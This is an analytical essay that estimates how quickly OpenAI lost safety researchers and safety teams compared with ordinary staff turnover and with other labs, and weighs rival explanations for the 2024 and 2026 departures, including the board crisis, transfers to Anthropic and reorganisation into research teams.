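A rate is more useful if it gives a prediction people can check. Two years is three eight-month periods, so at the eight-month rate the number still at OpenAI in August 2026 would be 16 × (16/30)³, or about 2.4. The table gives the equivalent figure for each window and for both ends of the simple 95% interval.

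| Window | Share of the 30 lost | Loss rate per year | Half-life | Expected to remain of the 16 in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 30% | 0.54 | 15 months | 5 |
| 8 months | 47% (Kokotajlo's count) | 0.94 | 9 months | 2 or 3 |
| 8 months | 64% | 1.53 | 5 months | Fewer than 1 |
| 12 months | 30% | 0.36 | 23 months | 8 |
| 12 months | 47% (Kokotajlo's count) | 0.63 | 13 months | 4 or 5 |
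| 12 months | 64% | 1.02 | 8 months | 2 |

There is good reason to expect the higher numbers. The 16 had already seen the board crisis, the end of Superalignment and the exit of nearly half their colleagues, and had decided to stay. Those about to leave had mostly left, so the loss rate among the rest should have fallen. But losing colleagues makes a workplace lonelier, and a researcher who stayed mainly for one or two friends may follow them out. Over two years, I expect the early exit of those most likely to leave to affect the loss rate more than loneliness does, though there is no data on this.

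The public record isn't yet enough to settle the matter. Of the senior people who have left since the count, Miles Brundage probably belonged to Kokotajlo's group, given his job. Johannes Heidecke's membership is less certain, because he worked partly on current products. He stayed for 23 months after the count, but even at the eight-month rate one person in six would stay that long, so his stay alone is no evidence against that rate.

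A proper check needs the names of the 16. The author lists on OpenAI's safety papers from 2023 and early 2024 would supply many of them. If eight were still doing safety work at OpenAI, the eight-month rate would be very hard to defend, because it would leave that many only about once in a thousand tries, or somewhat more often if people tend to stay or leave in groups. If two or three were, the rate would look about right and the sorting effect would be weak.

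### An older group of employees

Obsolete's count, in which five of Brundage's 29 co-authors remained, gives a rough comparison over a longer period. If the losses occurred over an average of five years, the loss rate is about 0.35 a year and the half-life is about two years. Moving the average start by a year in either direction changes the half-life by only about five months. Sampling error matters more, since the 95% interval for the half-life is about 16 to 39 months.

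This is much slower than the 2024 loss. OpenAI lost 14 of Kokotajlo's 30 people in eight months, compared with about six at the older group's rate. At the 2024 rate, probably none of the 29 authors would have stayed five years.

The comparison is imperfect because some of the authors were not safety staff. But the older group includes people who left together to found Anthropic, so its average already contains one wave of departures. Most likely, losses at OpenAI came in waves, with fewer departures in the years between. If so, the 2024 rate describes a wave, and extending it for a decade assumes that the wave lasts that long.

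### Departures without new hires

None of these figures accounts for new hires. At a loss rate of 0.94 a year, a group of 30 needs about 28 hires a year to stay at 30. That is a lot for one small group, but OpenAI's total workforce grew by about 930 people in the eleven months to October 2024.

Kokotajlo seems to have meant that 16 of the original 30 remained, though his wording leaves even that in some doubt. If he meant that 16 people were doing the work in August, and four of them were recent arrivals, then only 12 of the original group were left and the half-life was about 6 months.

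Growth did at least as much as the departures to reduce AGI safety's share of the company, which fell from 3.9% (30 of 770 employees) to 0.9% (16 of 1,700). Growth alone would have cut the share to 1.8%, and the departures alone would have cut it to 2.1%. The dates don't quite match, since Kokotajlo gave his count two months before the later headcount. To keep its share at 3.9%, the group would have needed 66 members by October 2024, so OpenAI would have had to hire about 50 people for it. There is no sign that it did, but it also didn't publish a number.

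Critics who point only to the resignations therefore miss about half of the problem, at least on this measure. A company can fix that half more easily, since it can hire new people but can't make the people who left come back.

### How long safety teams last

Team lifespans give a separate estimate. Superalignment lasted about 10 months and Mission Alignment about 16. *AI's DEFCON Team* (Das, 2023) covered OpenAI's announcement of Preparedness on 27 October 2023. If that team closed at the end of July 2026, as the Financial Times reported and OpenAI denies, it lasted about 33 months.

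If all three teams closed, their average life was (10 + 16 + 33) / 3, or about 20 months. If Preparedness is still open, that average is too low, because the team's life will be longer than 33 months. Dropping Preparedness and averaging the other two gives 13 months, which is even lower because it leaves out the team that lasted longest.

The standard estimate of a team's mean life is the total number of months the teams existed divided by the number that closed. The three teams existed for a total of 59 months up to the end of July 2026. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether a reorganization closed one of them, Preparedness. Counting it as open leaves two closures and a mean life of about 30 months, while counting it as closed reduces the mean to about 20 months. The corresponding half-lives, which are about 0.69 of the mean, are 20 and 14 months.

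Having only three teams adds far more uncertainty than that. If closures happen at random at a constant rate, three closures in 59 months are compatible with OpenAI's safety teams having a true mean life of anywhere from about eight months to about eight years.

Two more teams belong in the calculation, and both have unclear start dates. Safety Systems still exists, and techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) shows that it was there by 18 December 2023, so it was at least 31 months old at the end of July 2026. AGI Readiness closed in October 2024, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced when it started. CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage* says that he led the Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams, which could mean two units or one unit under successive names. A reasonable guess for how long AGI Readiness lasted is six months if it was a new unit,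 or 36 months if it was an older team that had changed its name.

Superalignment's start date is also debatable. OpenAI already had an alignment team under Leike, and when Superalignment began, he said most of that team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Under the counting rule for renamed teams, Superalignment was arguably a continuation of the group that Paul Christiano had led from 2017, which would make the team nearly seven years old when it closed.

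| Teams in the calculation | Mean life if Preparedness is open | Mean life if Preparedness closed |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, Mission Alignment and Preparedness | 30 months | 20 months |
| The same, with Safety Systems and AGI Readiness (6 months) | 32 months | 24 months |
| The same, but AGI Readiness lasted 36 months | 42 months | 32 months |
| All five, with AGI Readiness at 6 months and Superalignment dated from mid-2017 | 56 months | 42 months |

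The highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest, though the only dispute about what happened at OpenAI is over Preparedness. The rest of the difference comes from guesses about a start date and a decision about whether a renamed team counts as a new one. I think the last row is the most defensible for judging how long OpenAI kept a group of people working on alignment. The shorter lifetimes suit other purposes, such as predicting how long a newly announced team will keep its name.

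### Teams that nobody noticed

The list is also biased towards teams that closed. Each surviving team it omits would add months to the total without adding a closure. The original three teams have a mean life of 20 months. Adding one team that had run undisturbed for 33 months would raise the mean to 31 months, and adding two such teams would raise it to 42.

Journalists don't agree on which closures to count. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (July 2026) listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A month later, TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment.

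Both lists also omit OpenAI's trust and safety division, which dealt with present-day harms. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to techyes's summary of a report in The Information, OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. That can't be quite right, because OpenAI had announced Superalignment in the month Willner left. But if the division did close, it should count as another loss, with an unknown start date. The reorganization that created one of the record's longest-lived teams would then also have ended this one.

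A team can survive while its leaders change often. Preparedness had three heads in its 33 months. Aleksander Madry led it for about nine months, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela for about eight and Dylan Scandinaro for about five, and it is unclear who was in charge for most of the time between Candela and Scandinaro. If the founding commitment depends on a leader with enough standing to delay a launch, the average tenure of seven months is more worrying than any of the team lifetimes, because most people need longer than that to learn whom they have to persuade.

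## Compare the losses with ordinary turnover

People often leave fast-growing technology companies, so heavy losses among safety staff point to a problem with safety only if comparable colleagues left at a lower rate. The colleagues' rate is the baseline turnover. For OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024, the ideal baseline would be the turnover of the company's other researchers in the same months, but nobody has published that figure. Two commercial datasets provide fairly close substitutes.

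### How long ordinary staff stay

The better-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. It reported retention of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The firm invests in technology startups and uses the report to advertise its data, but it does not list any of the four companies among its notable investments.

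These percentages are two-year survival rates, so OpenAI's loss rate is −ln(0.67)/2, or 0.20 a year. SignalFire's own report describes people who had joined at least two years earlier, and gives the share who were still there at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* also describes the Anthropic group as people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) instead describes Anthropic's 80% as the rate for employees hired over the last two years. On that reading, a typical person in the count had joined only about a year earlier, and the loss rates would be about 0.43 a year at OpenAI and 0.23 at Anthropic.

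| Company | Still there after two years | Loss rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 6.2 years |
| DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | 5.6 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | 3.1 years |

The figures cover all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, and Meta's covers the whole company because its AI division has no LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. People who change jobs without updating their profiles still look like employees of their old company, so the true departure rates are probably a little higher.

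SignalFire (2026) gives no newer retention figures for the labs. It puts attrition at 12 large technology companies, including Meta, at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design, presumably per year. Both rates are well below Meta's 0.22, probably because the 2025 figures follow people through their first two years, when bad matches become apparent, while the 2026 figures seem to cover all employees, including engineers who have been there for a decade.

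A separate dataset gives a similar result for OpenAI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki excludes managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its data is a better match for safety researchers. The published figures don't include a loss rate, but they show that in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22.

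If a lab hires *R* people for every leaver and its headcount grows at a continuous rate *g*, its loss rate is

r = g / (R − 1)

because growth is whatever remains of hiring after replacing the leavers. Zeki puts growth in technical staff at about 97% a year at OpenAI, which makes *g* = ln 1.97, or 0.68, and the loss rate 0.68/4.7, or 0.14. Anthropic's growth of 152% a year gives 0.04. Dividing by the headcount at the start of the year instead gives 0.21 and 0.07, because that method sets the exits of people who joined mid-year against the smaller workforce of January. The growth figures also seem to be averages since 2022, while the hiring ratios are for 2025. If OpenAI grew more slowly in 2025 than its average, its loss rate was lower too.

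So ordinary staff leave OpenAI at a rate of roughly 0.14 to 0.20 a year, similar to the rate at the 1990s Silicon Valley firms in the Stanford project, which lost about 13% of their staff annually.

### The excess among safety staff

By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, the group fell from about 30 people to about 16. That is a loss rate of 0.94 a year if the losses took eight months and 0.63 if they took twelve. Subtracting the rate of ordinary turnover gives the excess loss rate.

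| Baseline for OpenAI | Rate per year | Expected to leave out of 30 in 8 months | Excess, 8-month window | Excess, 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeki, technical staff | 0.14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| SignalFire, two-year survival | 0.20 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| SignalFire, as Nolan words it | 0.43 | 7 or 8 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, safety staff left three to five times as fast as OpenAI's staff overall. Ordinary turnover would account for four or five of the 14 departures, and the other nine or ten need another explanation.

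I think the losses exceeded ordinary turnover, but the size of the excess is very uncertain. If we treat the 30 as independent, the lowest plausible loss is 30% over twelve months, or 0.36 a year, which is well above the ordinary rate of 0.20. Allowing for people who left together lowers that to 21%, or 0.24 a year, which is only slightly above ordinary turnover.

The older group of employees also left faster than the baseline, but by a smaller margin. Five of the 29 OpenAI authors who wrote with Miles Brundage in 2019 and 2020 were still there about five years later, while at the baseline rate of 0.20 a year about 11 would have remained. For comparison, Zeki counts 29 named authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By August 2026, also about five years later, 13 had left and 16 remained. That is a loss rate of 0.12 a year, the same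 as SignalFire's figure for DeepMind as a whole. But the OpenAI authors include the people who left to found Anthropic, and one group exit like that has a large effect on a sample of 29.

At the baseline rate of 0.20 a year, a lab keeps about 13% of its original staff after ten years, even if nobody leaves over a disagreement. A founding commitment that has to last a decade therefore can't depend on the original employees staying.

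### OpenAI closes its other teams too

OpenAI has also closed teams that had nothing to do with safety. In 2016 it set out to build a robot that could do basic housework, and in October 2019 it showed a mechanical hand turning a Rubik's Cube. A year later it shut the robotics team down. *Bye Bye Bots* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, blamed a lack of training data.

OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team and then closed it again in November 2026. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the researchers moved to the main research organization under Mark Chen and the hardware staff to the product organization under Greg Brockman. A spokesperson presented this as a way to speed up robotics, not a retreat from it. OpenAI had similarly described the end of Superalignment as a deeper integration of the work. The robotics closure also had a technical reason, since the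 company's general-purpose models had proved able to control robots directly.

The second team's lifespan depends on the start date chosen, as it does with safety teams. Shao dates the team from 2024. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, counts 166 days from Sam Altman's public launch of "OpenAI Robotics" with 19 job openings. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports Altman's account, in which the team grew out of a research programme on simulating the world. That programme had also absorbed the staff of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after the company shut the Sora app.

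Some of the Sora staff may therefore have lost their team twice within a year, much as the AGI Readiness projects did. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, resigned in April 2026, weeks after OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the product, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Money was part of the reason for the closures. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests", and Shao reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the most recent quarter.

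For a fair comparison between the two kinds of team, the table includes only teams that closed. It counts Preparedness as closed, which OpenAI disputes, and dates Sora from February 2024, when OpenAI first showed it. Under the shorter dating, AGI Readiness lasted six months and the second robotics team 166 days. Under the longer dating, AGI Readiness lasted 36 months and the second robotics team about 28.

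| Closed teams at OpenAI | Mean life, shorter dating | Mean life, longer dating |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment, Preparedness | 16 months | 24 months |
| Both robotics teams and Sora | 28 months | 35 months |
| Second robotics team and Sora only | 15 months | 27 months |

The safety teams had shorter lives on average than the other three, but the whole gap comes from the first robotics team, which started when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory. Among teams that started after 2022, there is no clear difference, and there are too few teams to detect one. If both kinds of team had the same average life and closed at random, averages of four teams and three teams would differ by a factor of two or more nearly 40% of the time.

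Team closures at OpenAI are therefore poor evidence that the company treats safety worse than its other work, but they aren't very reassuring either. OpenAI dropped Sora to free computing power for its core products, and it decided that robotics no longer needed its own team. If safety teams last about as long as those, OpenAI seems to treat them as teams it can dissolve when its plans change. A merger may also do more harm to a safety team's work than to a robotics team's. Robotics researchers want the main models to improve as fast as possible, while safety researchers sometimes have to argue for holding them back, which is harder from inside the group that builds them.

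Other labs close teams as well. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that in November 2026 the SpaceX group that absorbed xAI laid off around 60 people who worked on video and image generation. That is twice the size of Kokotajlo's whole group, and these people lost their jobs instead of moving to other teams. Some of DeepMind's moves look more like OpenAI's. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within a year, although their work had won a Nobel Prize.

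### Executives and founders

Most of the senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 didn't work on safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI's executive exodus continues* counted a dozen departures by mid-August. Three of the twelve, Johannes Heidecke, Chloé Bakalar and Joshua Achiam, had held safety or ethics posts. The others ran areas such as revenue, marketing, applications, robotics hardware and video. Whether a quarter is a high share for a small function depends on how many of OpenAI's senior posts concern safety, and nobody has counted them.

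The dozen is a rough count. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reports at least 11 departures between April and mid-July alone, including three leaders of the Stargate computing project who went to Meta. Financial Express lists none of those three, but it includes Fidji Simo, who became a part-time adviser.

Their reasons and lengths of service vary widely. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) attributes Simo's change to her health and says that Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, left to recover from cancer. Denise Dresser had been chief revenue officer for eight months, while Brad Lightcap had been at OpenAI for eight years and Achiam for almost nine. Achiam's account comes closest to the founding commitment, since he said he could see himself working on AI safety from outside a frontier lab.

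Founders matter more for imprinting because their choices set the imprint. OpenAI's 2015 announcement named 11 people, counting its co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk. Musk left the board in 2018. Altman and Brockman still run the company, and Zaremba may still be there, so two or three of the 11 remain after almost 11 years. That is a loss rate of 0.12 to 0.16 a year, slightly below SignalFire's rate for ordinary staff.

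Anthropic has lost none of its co-founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that all seven were still together five years after the founding. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* names them from the company's filing to go public: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The filing leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

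If Anthropic's seven founders had left at the same rate as its ordinary staff, the chance that all of them would still be there would be about 1%, so founders are much more attached to the company than other employees are. Counting eight founders instead of seven doesn't change the result. However, at least 11 people came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and it is less clear that all of them stayed.

xAI is the opposite case. Musk launched it in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported the last two exits on 28 March 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026) dates the first to mid-2024. On those dates the average stay was at most 29 months, which makes the loss rate at least 0.41 a year.

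The exits were concentrated at the end, which the average rate doesn't show. Only about half of xAI's founding team had left by 11 February, nine days after SpaceX bought the company, and the rest left within the next seven weeks. Jimmy Ba, who had led AI safety at xAI, left in February, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026).

| Lab | Founders counted | Time since founding | Still there | Loss rate per year |
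|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | Almost 11 years | 2 or 3 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Almost 6 years | 7 | 0, and probably below 0.07 |
| xAI | 11, without Musk | Under 3 years | 0 | At least 0.41 |

Founders also leave labs for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, so this table can't be read simply as a ranking of commitment to safety, with Anthropic at the top. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, lost three co-founders within a year of its public launch in February 2025. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) quote a former OpenAI researcher who attributed the exits mainly to money. Zoph was on the list of people leaving OpenAI by August.

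### Which way the comparison leans

Timing probably distorts the excess most. Kokotajlo counted his colleagues in the aftermath of a boardroom crisis, while SignalFire's rate averages two years of each person's career, much of it in calmer months. Other OpenAI staff went through the same crisis, and Murati hired about 20 of them before she announced her company. The loss rate among those other staff in 2024 was probably above 0.20, so the excess in the table is probably too large. Baselines can also change quickly. DeepMind was hiring about 12 technical people for every one who left in the spring of 2023, and two for every one by the summer of 2026.

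Differences in job and seniority seem to work in the other direction. Engineers leave less often than sales staff, and people who have been at a company for several years leave less often than new recruits. SignalFire's 67% covers every kind of job over people's first two years. OpenAI's safety researchers in early 2024 should therefore have had a baseline below 0.20, so the excess calculated from 0.20 would be too small. However, some of them were well known, and well-known researchers get more job offers.

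Job offers make the excess harder to interpret. A safety researcher who was unhappy at OpenAI could go to Anthropic, which wanted exactly those skills, and SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. Part of the excess may therefore reflect good alternatives more than disappointment. OpenAI also made counteroffers, and Nolan (2025) cites reports of bonuses above $2 million for researchers whom Ilya Sutskever's new company was trying to hire. If most of that money went to people who make models more capable, it lowered the baseline and inflated the excess, but OpenAI's choice of whom to pay would also be evidence of its priorities.

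Shares affect comparisons of turnover between labs more than comparisons within one lab, because safety staff and their colleagues there hold the same kind of stock. Employees usually receive their shares in stages and lose the rest if they leave. Anthropic's staff have had a strong reason to wait for the stock market listing, and each of the seven founders holds roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's low turnover is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, and turnover could rise once people are free to sell. DeepMind's figure also looks better than it should, because the company reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they leave, which makes leaving less attractive.

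Suppose that OpenAI's other researchers left at twice the usual rate in 2024, or 0.40 a year. The excess among safety staff would then be 0.54 on the eight-month window and 0.23 on the twelve-month one, and I think the truth lies between those two figures. The assumed rate could be checked without inside information, because OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists contributors by name and by the part of the project they worked on. Counting how many of those outside safety had left by August 2024 would give a baseline from the same company in the same months.

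## Test the other explanations for the losses

OpenAI probably lost safety staff in 2024 faster than it lost comparable colleagues. A fading commitment to safety would explain the gap, but people have offered at least six other explanations, and several may be true at once. Each should produce somewhat different patterns in who left, where they went and what became of their work, so observers can partly tell them apart.

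### How much a wave of departures should change your mind

Salib (2024), a law professor, wrote *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* days after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. He considered whether boardroom politics, the team having become obsolete, or honest disagreement about the danger might explain the losses. He rejected all three and concluded that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or the people leaving were deluded.

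Elimination works only if the list of rivals is complete and the evidence rules each of them out. Usually evidence just makes a rival somewhat less likely. A likelihood ratio measures how much less. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if decay) / P(evidence if no decay)

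Suppose an observer thinks the imaginary lab Kestrel is as likely as not to be losing its commitment to safety, which is odds of 1 to 1. Then a third of Kestrel's safety staff resign within a year. If such a wave of resignations happens at 40% of labs whose commitment is fading and 20% of labs whose commitment is not, it doubles the odds to 2 to 1, and the probability that Kestrel's commitment is fading rises from one half to two thirds. A more trusting observer who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would arrive at odds of 1 to 2, or one third, so the two would still disagree.

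An observer can easily misuse the method by counting the same evidence many times. If ten people resign and the observer gives each resignation a ratio of 2, the odds come out at 1,024 to 1, which is absurd if all ten were reacting to the same meeting. Another common mistake is to consider only how well decay explains the wave. The 40% is meaningful only when compared with the 20%, and estimating the 20% requires taking the rival explanations seriously.

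### Moving safety work into research teams

OpenAI's explanation is that it moved safety work closer to the people building the models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that after the company divided up the work of its Preparedness team in July 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

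There is a good argument for moving safety staff from a central team into engineering teams. TNW, which criticized the change, conceded that a central team's warnings can go ignored, partly because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. A biosecurity specialist who sits with the engineers can object to a dataset before they train on it, while a separate team may see only the finished model, a few weeks before launch. Many security departments have made the same change and called it an improvement.

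The argument against embedding safety specialists in other teams is mostly about independence. An embedded specialist reports to someone who wants the model finished and who probably decides on her promotion. Managers can overrule specialists one at a time, and nobody may notice that three small warnings from three groups add up to a large one. TNW's main worry was that no single team now sees the whole picture, so outsiders can't tell whom to hold responsible. A separate team can also ask for its own computing power, although Superalignment asked and, by Jan Leike's account, got too little.

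A company can embed safety staff in product teams and also keep a separate safety team, just as banks place risk staff alongside traders and also keep a risk department that can refuse a trade. Embedding is much less worrying if somebody outside the product teams can still say no. TNW writes that a named team was responsible for that decision under the old structure, which seems slightly too generous, because by April 2025 a separate group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, was already deciding whether a model needed more safeguards.

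If OpenAI only moved the work, most of the same people should still have been doing it afterwards, but in 2024 they weren't. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* looked at ten people credited on OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of a Superalignment grants programme, leaving out administrative and communications staff. By mid-May 2024, only three were still at the company. One of those three, Collin Burns, had left by late August, and another, Aleksander Madry, had moved to work on AI reasoning. Not all ten were safety staff to begin with, but at most one was still working on safety, which makes it hard to describe the change as integration.

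The explanation fits the events of 2026 better. Nobody appears to have lost a job when OpenAI reorganized Preparedness, and within weeks the company delayed a model because of its cyber risk. TNW cautions that the order of these events doesn't show a connection, but somebody at OpenAI evidently still had the power to delay a model.

### Leaving to do more outside

Miles Brundage gave this reason when he left OpenAI in 2024, as did Joe Benton when he left Anthropic for the evaluator METR in 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarizes New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reports that their motives varied a lot. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social change better outside a company. Former employees have also set up independent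 auditors, such as AVERI.

Better jobs elsewhere probably don't explain all the losses. They could attract safety staff even from a lab whose commitment hadn't changed, and they have improved since 2020, when neither METR nor the British government's AI Security Institute existed. Both hire the kind of people who work on safety at labs. But if outside jobs were the only cause, every lab should have lost safety staff at roughly the same time, and DeepMind's AGI safety team was growing quickly while OpenAI's shrank.

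People also moved in the opposite direction. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), describes their careers. Jasmine Wang led a team at the British institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. Both could have stayed outside, but they thought at the time that OpenAI was the better place to be.

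Staff who leave because they "can do more outside" may mean that the outside has improved or that the inside has got worse. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the news agency AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there was no time for it, and that only political action would slow the companies down (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). This is mostly a judgement about how urgent the problem is, so it is barely evidence of decay. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports, thought he should have stayed and fought for a change in the company's thinking, but that the pace inside made this next to impossible (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). His reason is evidence of decay, or at least of a company that had stopped listening to its staff.

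不懂经 argues that the eight left because they lost trust in the people running the labs, since they had already known about the danger when they joined. One complaint was that leaders listened attentively, promised to change and then did nothing. If that is typical, much of this explanation describes the labs' weakening commitment to safety as the leavers experienced it. However, people who agree to a magazine interview about why they quit are probably angrier than those who quietly took a job at a university.

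### One lab's loss as another's gain

In late May 2024, less than two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro (2024) noted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that the job sounded almost identical to his old one and that Anthropic had benefited most from such exits. If the founding commitment moves with the people who hold it, counting departures at one lab would record a transfer as a loss.

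This weakens the most persuasive part of Salib's case. He argued that a researcher worried about AI would struggle to find a better job than one at OpenAI, which had the best models and enormous resources. Leaving would therefore make sense only if the company had abandoned safety. But Leike had a near-equivalent job about a week after Salib's article appeared. If researchers can change labs that easily, a modest disappointment could be enough to make one leave.

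Staff who move to another lab may not be a loss to the industry. The 14 leavers Daniel Kokotajlo counted probably included Leike and John Schulman, who both went to Anthropic. If those two carried on the same work there, the industry lost 12 people rather than 14, and the half-life estimated from those eight months rises from about 9 months to 11. If seven of the 14 had done the same, it would rise to about 21 months. Nobody has published where all 14 went, so the true figure for the industry could lie anywhere in that range or beyond it. For OpenAI itself the figure stays at about 9 months, because work done at Anthropic does not restore OpenAI's character.

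Whether the transfer is harmless for the world depends on how research and risk add up across labs. Twenty safety researchers at each of two labs probably achieve more than forty at one, since some safety work, such as checking a particular model before launch, has to happen where the model is. The danger may also come mainly from the least careful lab at the frontier, in which case moving careful people away from that lab makes the danger worse. But five researchers with enough computing power may well achieve more than twenty whose requests for it go unanswered.

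A transfer can also create a rival. Shaya Zarkesh, who blames much of Anthropic's racing on its distrust of rivals, told his former colleagues that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence. He now thinks he was also too prejudiced against Sam Altman. Anthropic's founders may have carried a real commitment to safety out of OpenAI and, in doing so, made it harder for the two companies to slow down together.

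People have moved in both directions since then. Tomek Korbak, another of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had worked at Anthropic earlier, and OpenAI hired the last head of Preparedness from Anthropic too. A fair test of this explanation would count arrivals as well as exits and weight both by seniority.

### The struggle for control in November 2023

A more political explanation is that, after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman, his opponents left or his supporters pushed them out. If so, the departures should be concentrated among those opponents, begin soon after the crisis and die down once they have gone. Gradual decay would produce losses both before and after the crisis, whichever side people had taken.

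The 2024 wave fits the political account well. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who left between February and mid-May. Four of them (Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe) appear not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although Leike did call on the board to resign. About 95% of staff signed, so a random sample of eight employees would include at least four non-signers only about once in 2,700 draws. The timing is also suggestive. Altman rejoined the board in March, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever.

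But safety staff may have refused to sign because they already distrusted Altman on safety, so the pattern doesn't show whether the fight was over power or priorities. Kokotajlo wrote that he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, which is about priorities. The non-signers who didn't work on safety would make a better test, though nobody seems to have tracked what happened to them. There must have been some, since 5% of 770 employees is nearly 40 people. If they left as quickly as the safety staff did, the cause was mostly which side people had taken, and if they stayed, it was mostly safety.

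The crisis also makes the wave weaker evidence of decay. In the invented example, a wave was twice as likely with decay as without it. Suppose everyone knows Kestrel has had a boardroom fight, which makes a wave likely in any case, say 75% with decay and 60% without. The ratio falls to 1.25, and a 50% probability of decay rises only to 56%. The fight might still be evidence of decay, particularly if the directors started it because they no longer trusted what the chief executive told them about safety. That is a separate inference, though, and an observer who has counted the fight shouldn't count it again through the resignations it caused.

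The November 2023 crisis can't explain all the losses. The group that founded Anthropic left about three years earlier, and Brundage left in October 2024 even though he was among the first to sign the letter supporting Altman. Korbak and Balesni joined, and Wang rejoined, after it ended. The crisis most likely set off the 2024 wave of departures among people who already had doubts.

### A quarrel about which risks matter

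Another explanation is that the people who left were wrong about the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote after Superalignment closed that people who gather around the idea of an approaching catastrophe fall into a "spiral of purity", become toxic to the organization that pays them, and eventually leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* quotes him and sets out the underlying theory that OpenAI cut the team after realizing it had overestimated the risk from AGI. In a milder version, nobody was wrong about the danger, and the company shifted its attention from superintelligence to the harms of products people already use.

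If either version were true, people who worried about superintelligence should leave while work on present-day harms holds steady or grows, and OpenAI's leaders should sound less alarmed than before. The leaders did not sound less alarmed. Schulman, who took over Leike's role, thought AGI could arrive within two or three years and said OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment if it came sooner than expected. Salib adds that if safety research had become pointless, Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. He also thinks the ten months that Superalignment lasted were far too short a time to stop believing in such a grave danger.

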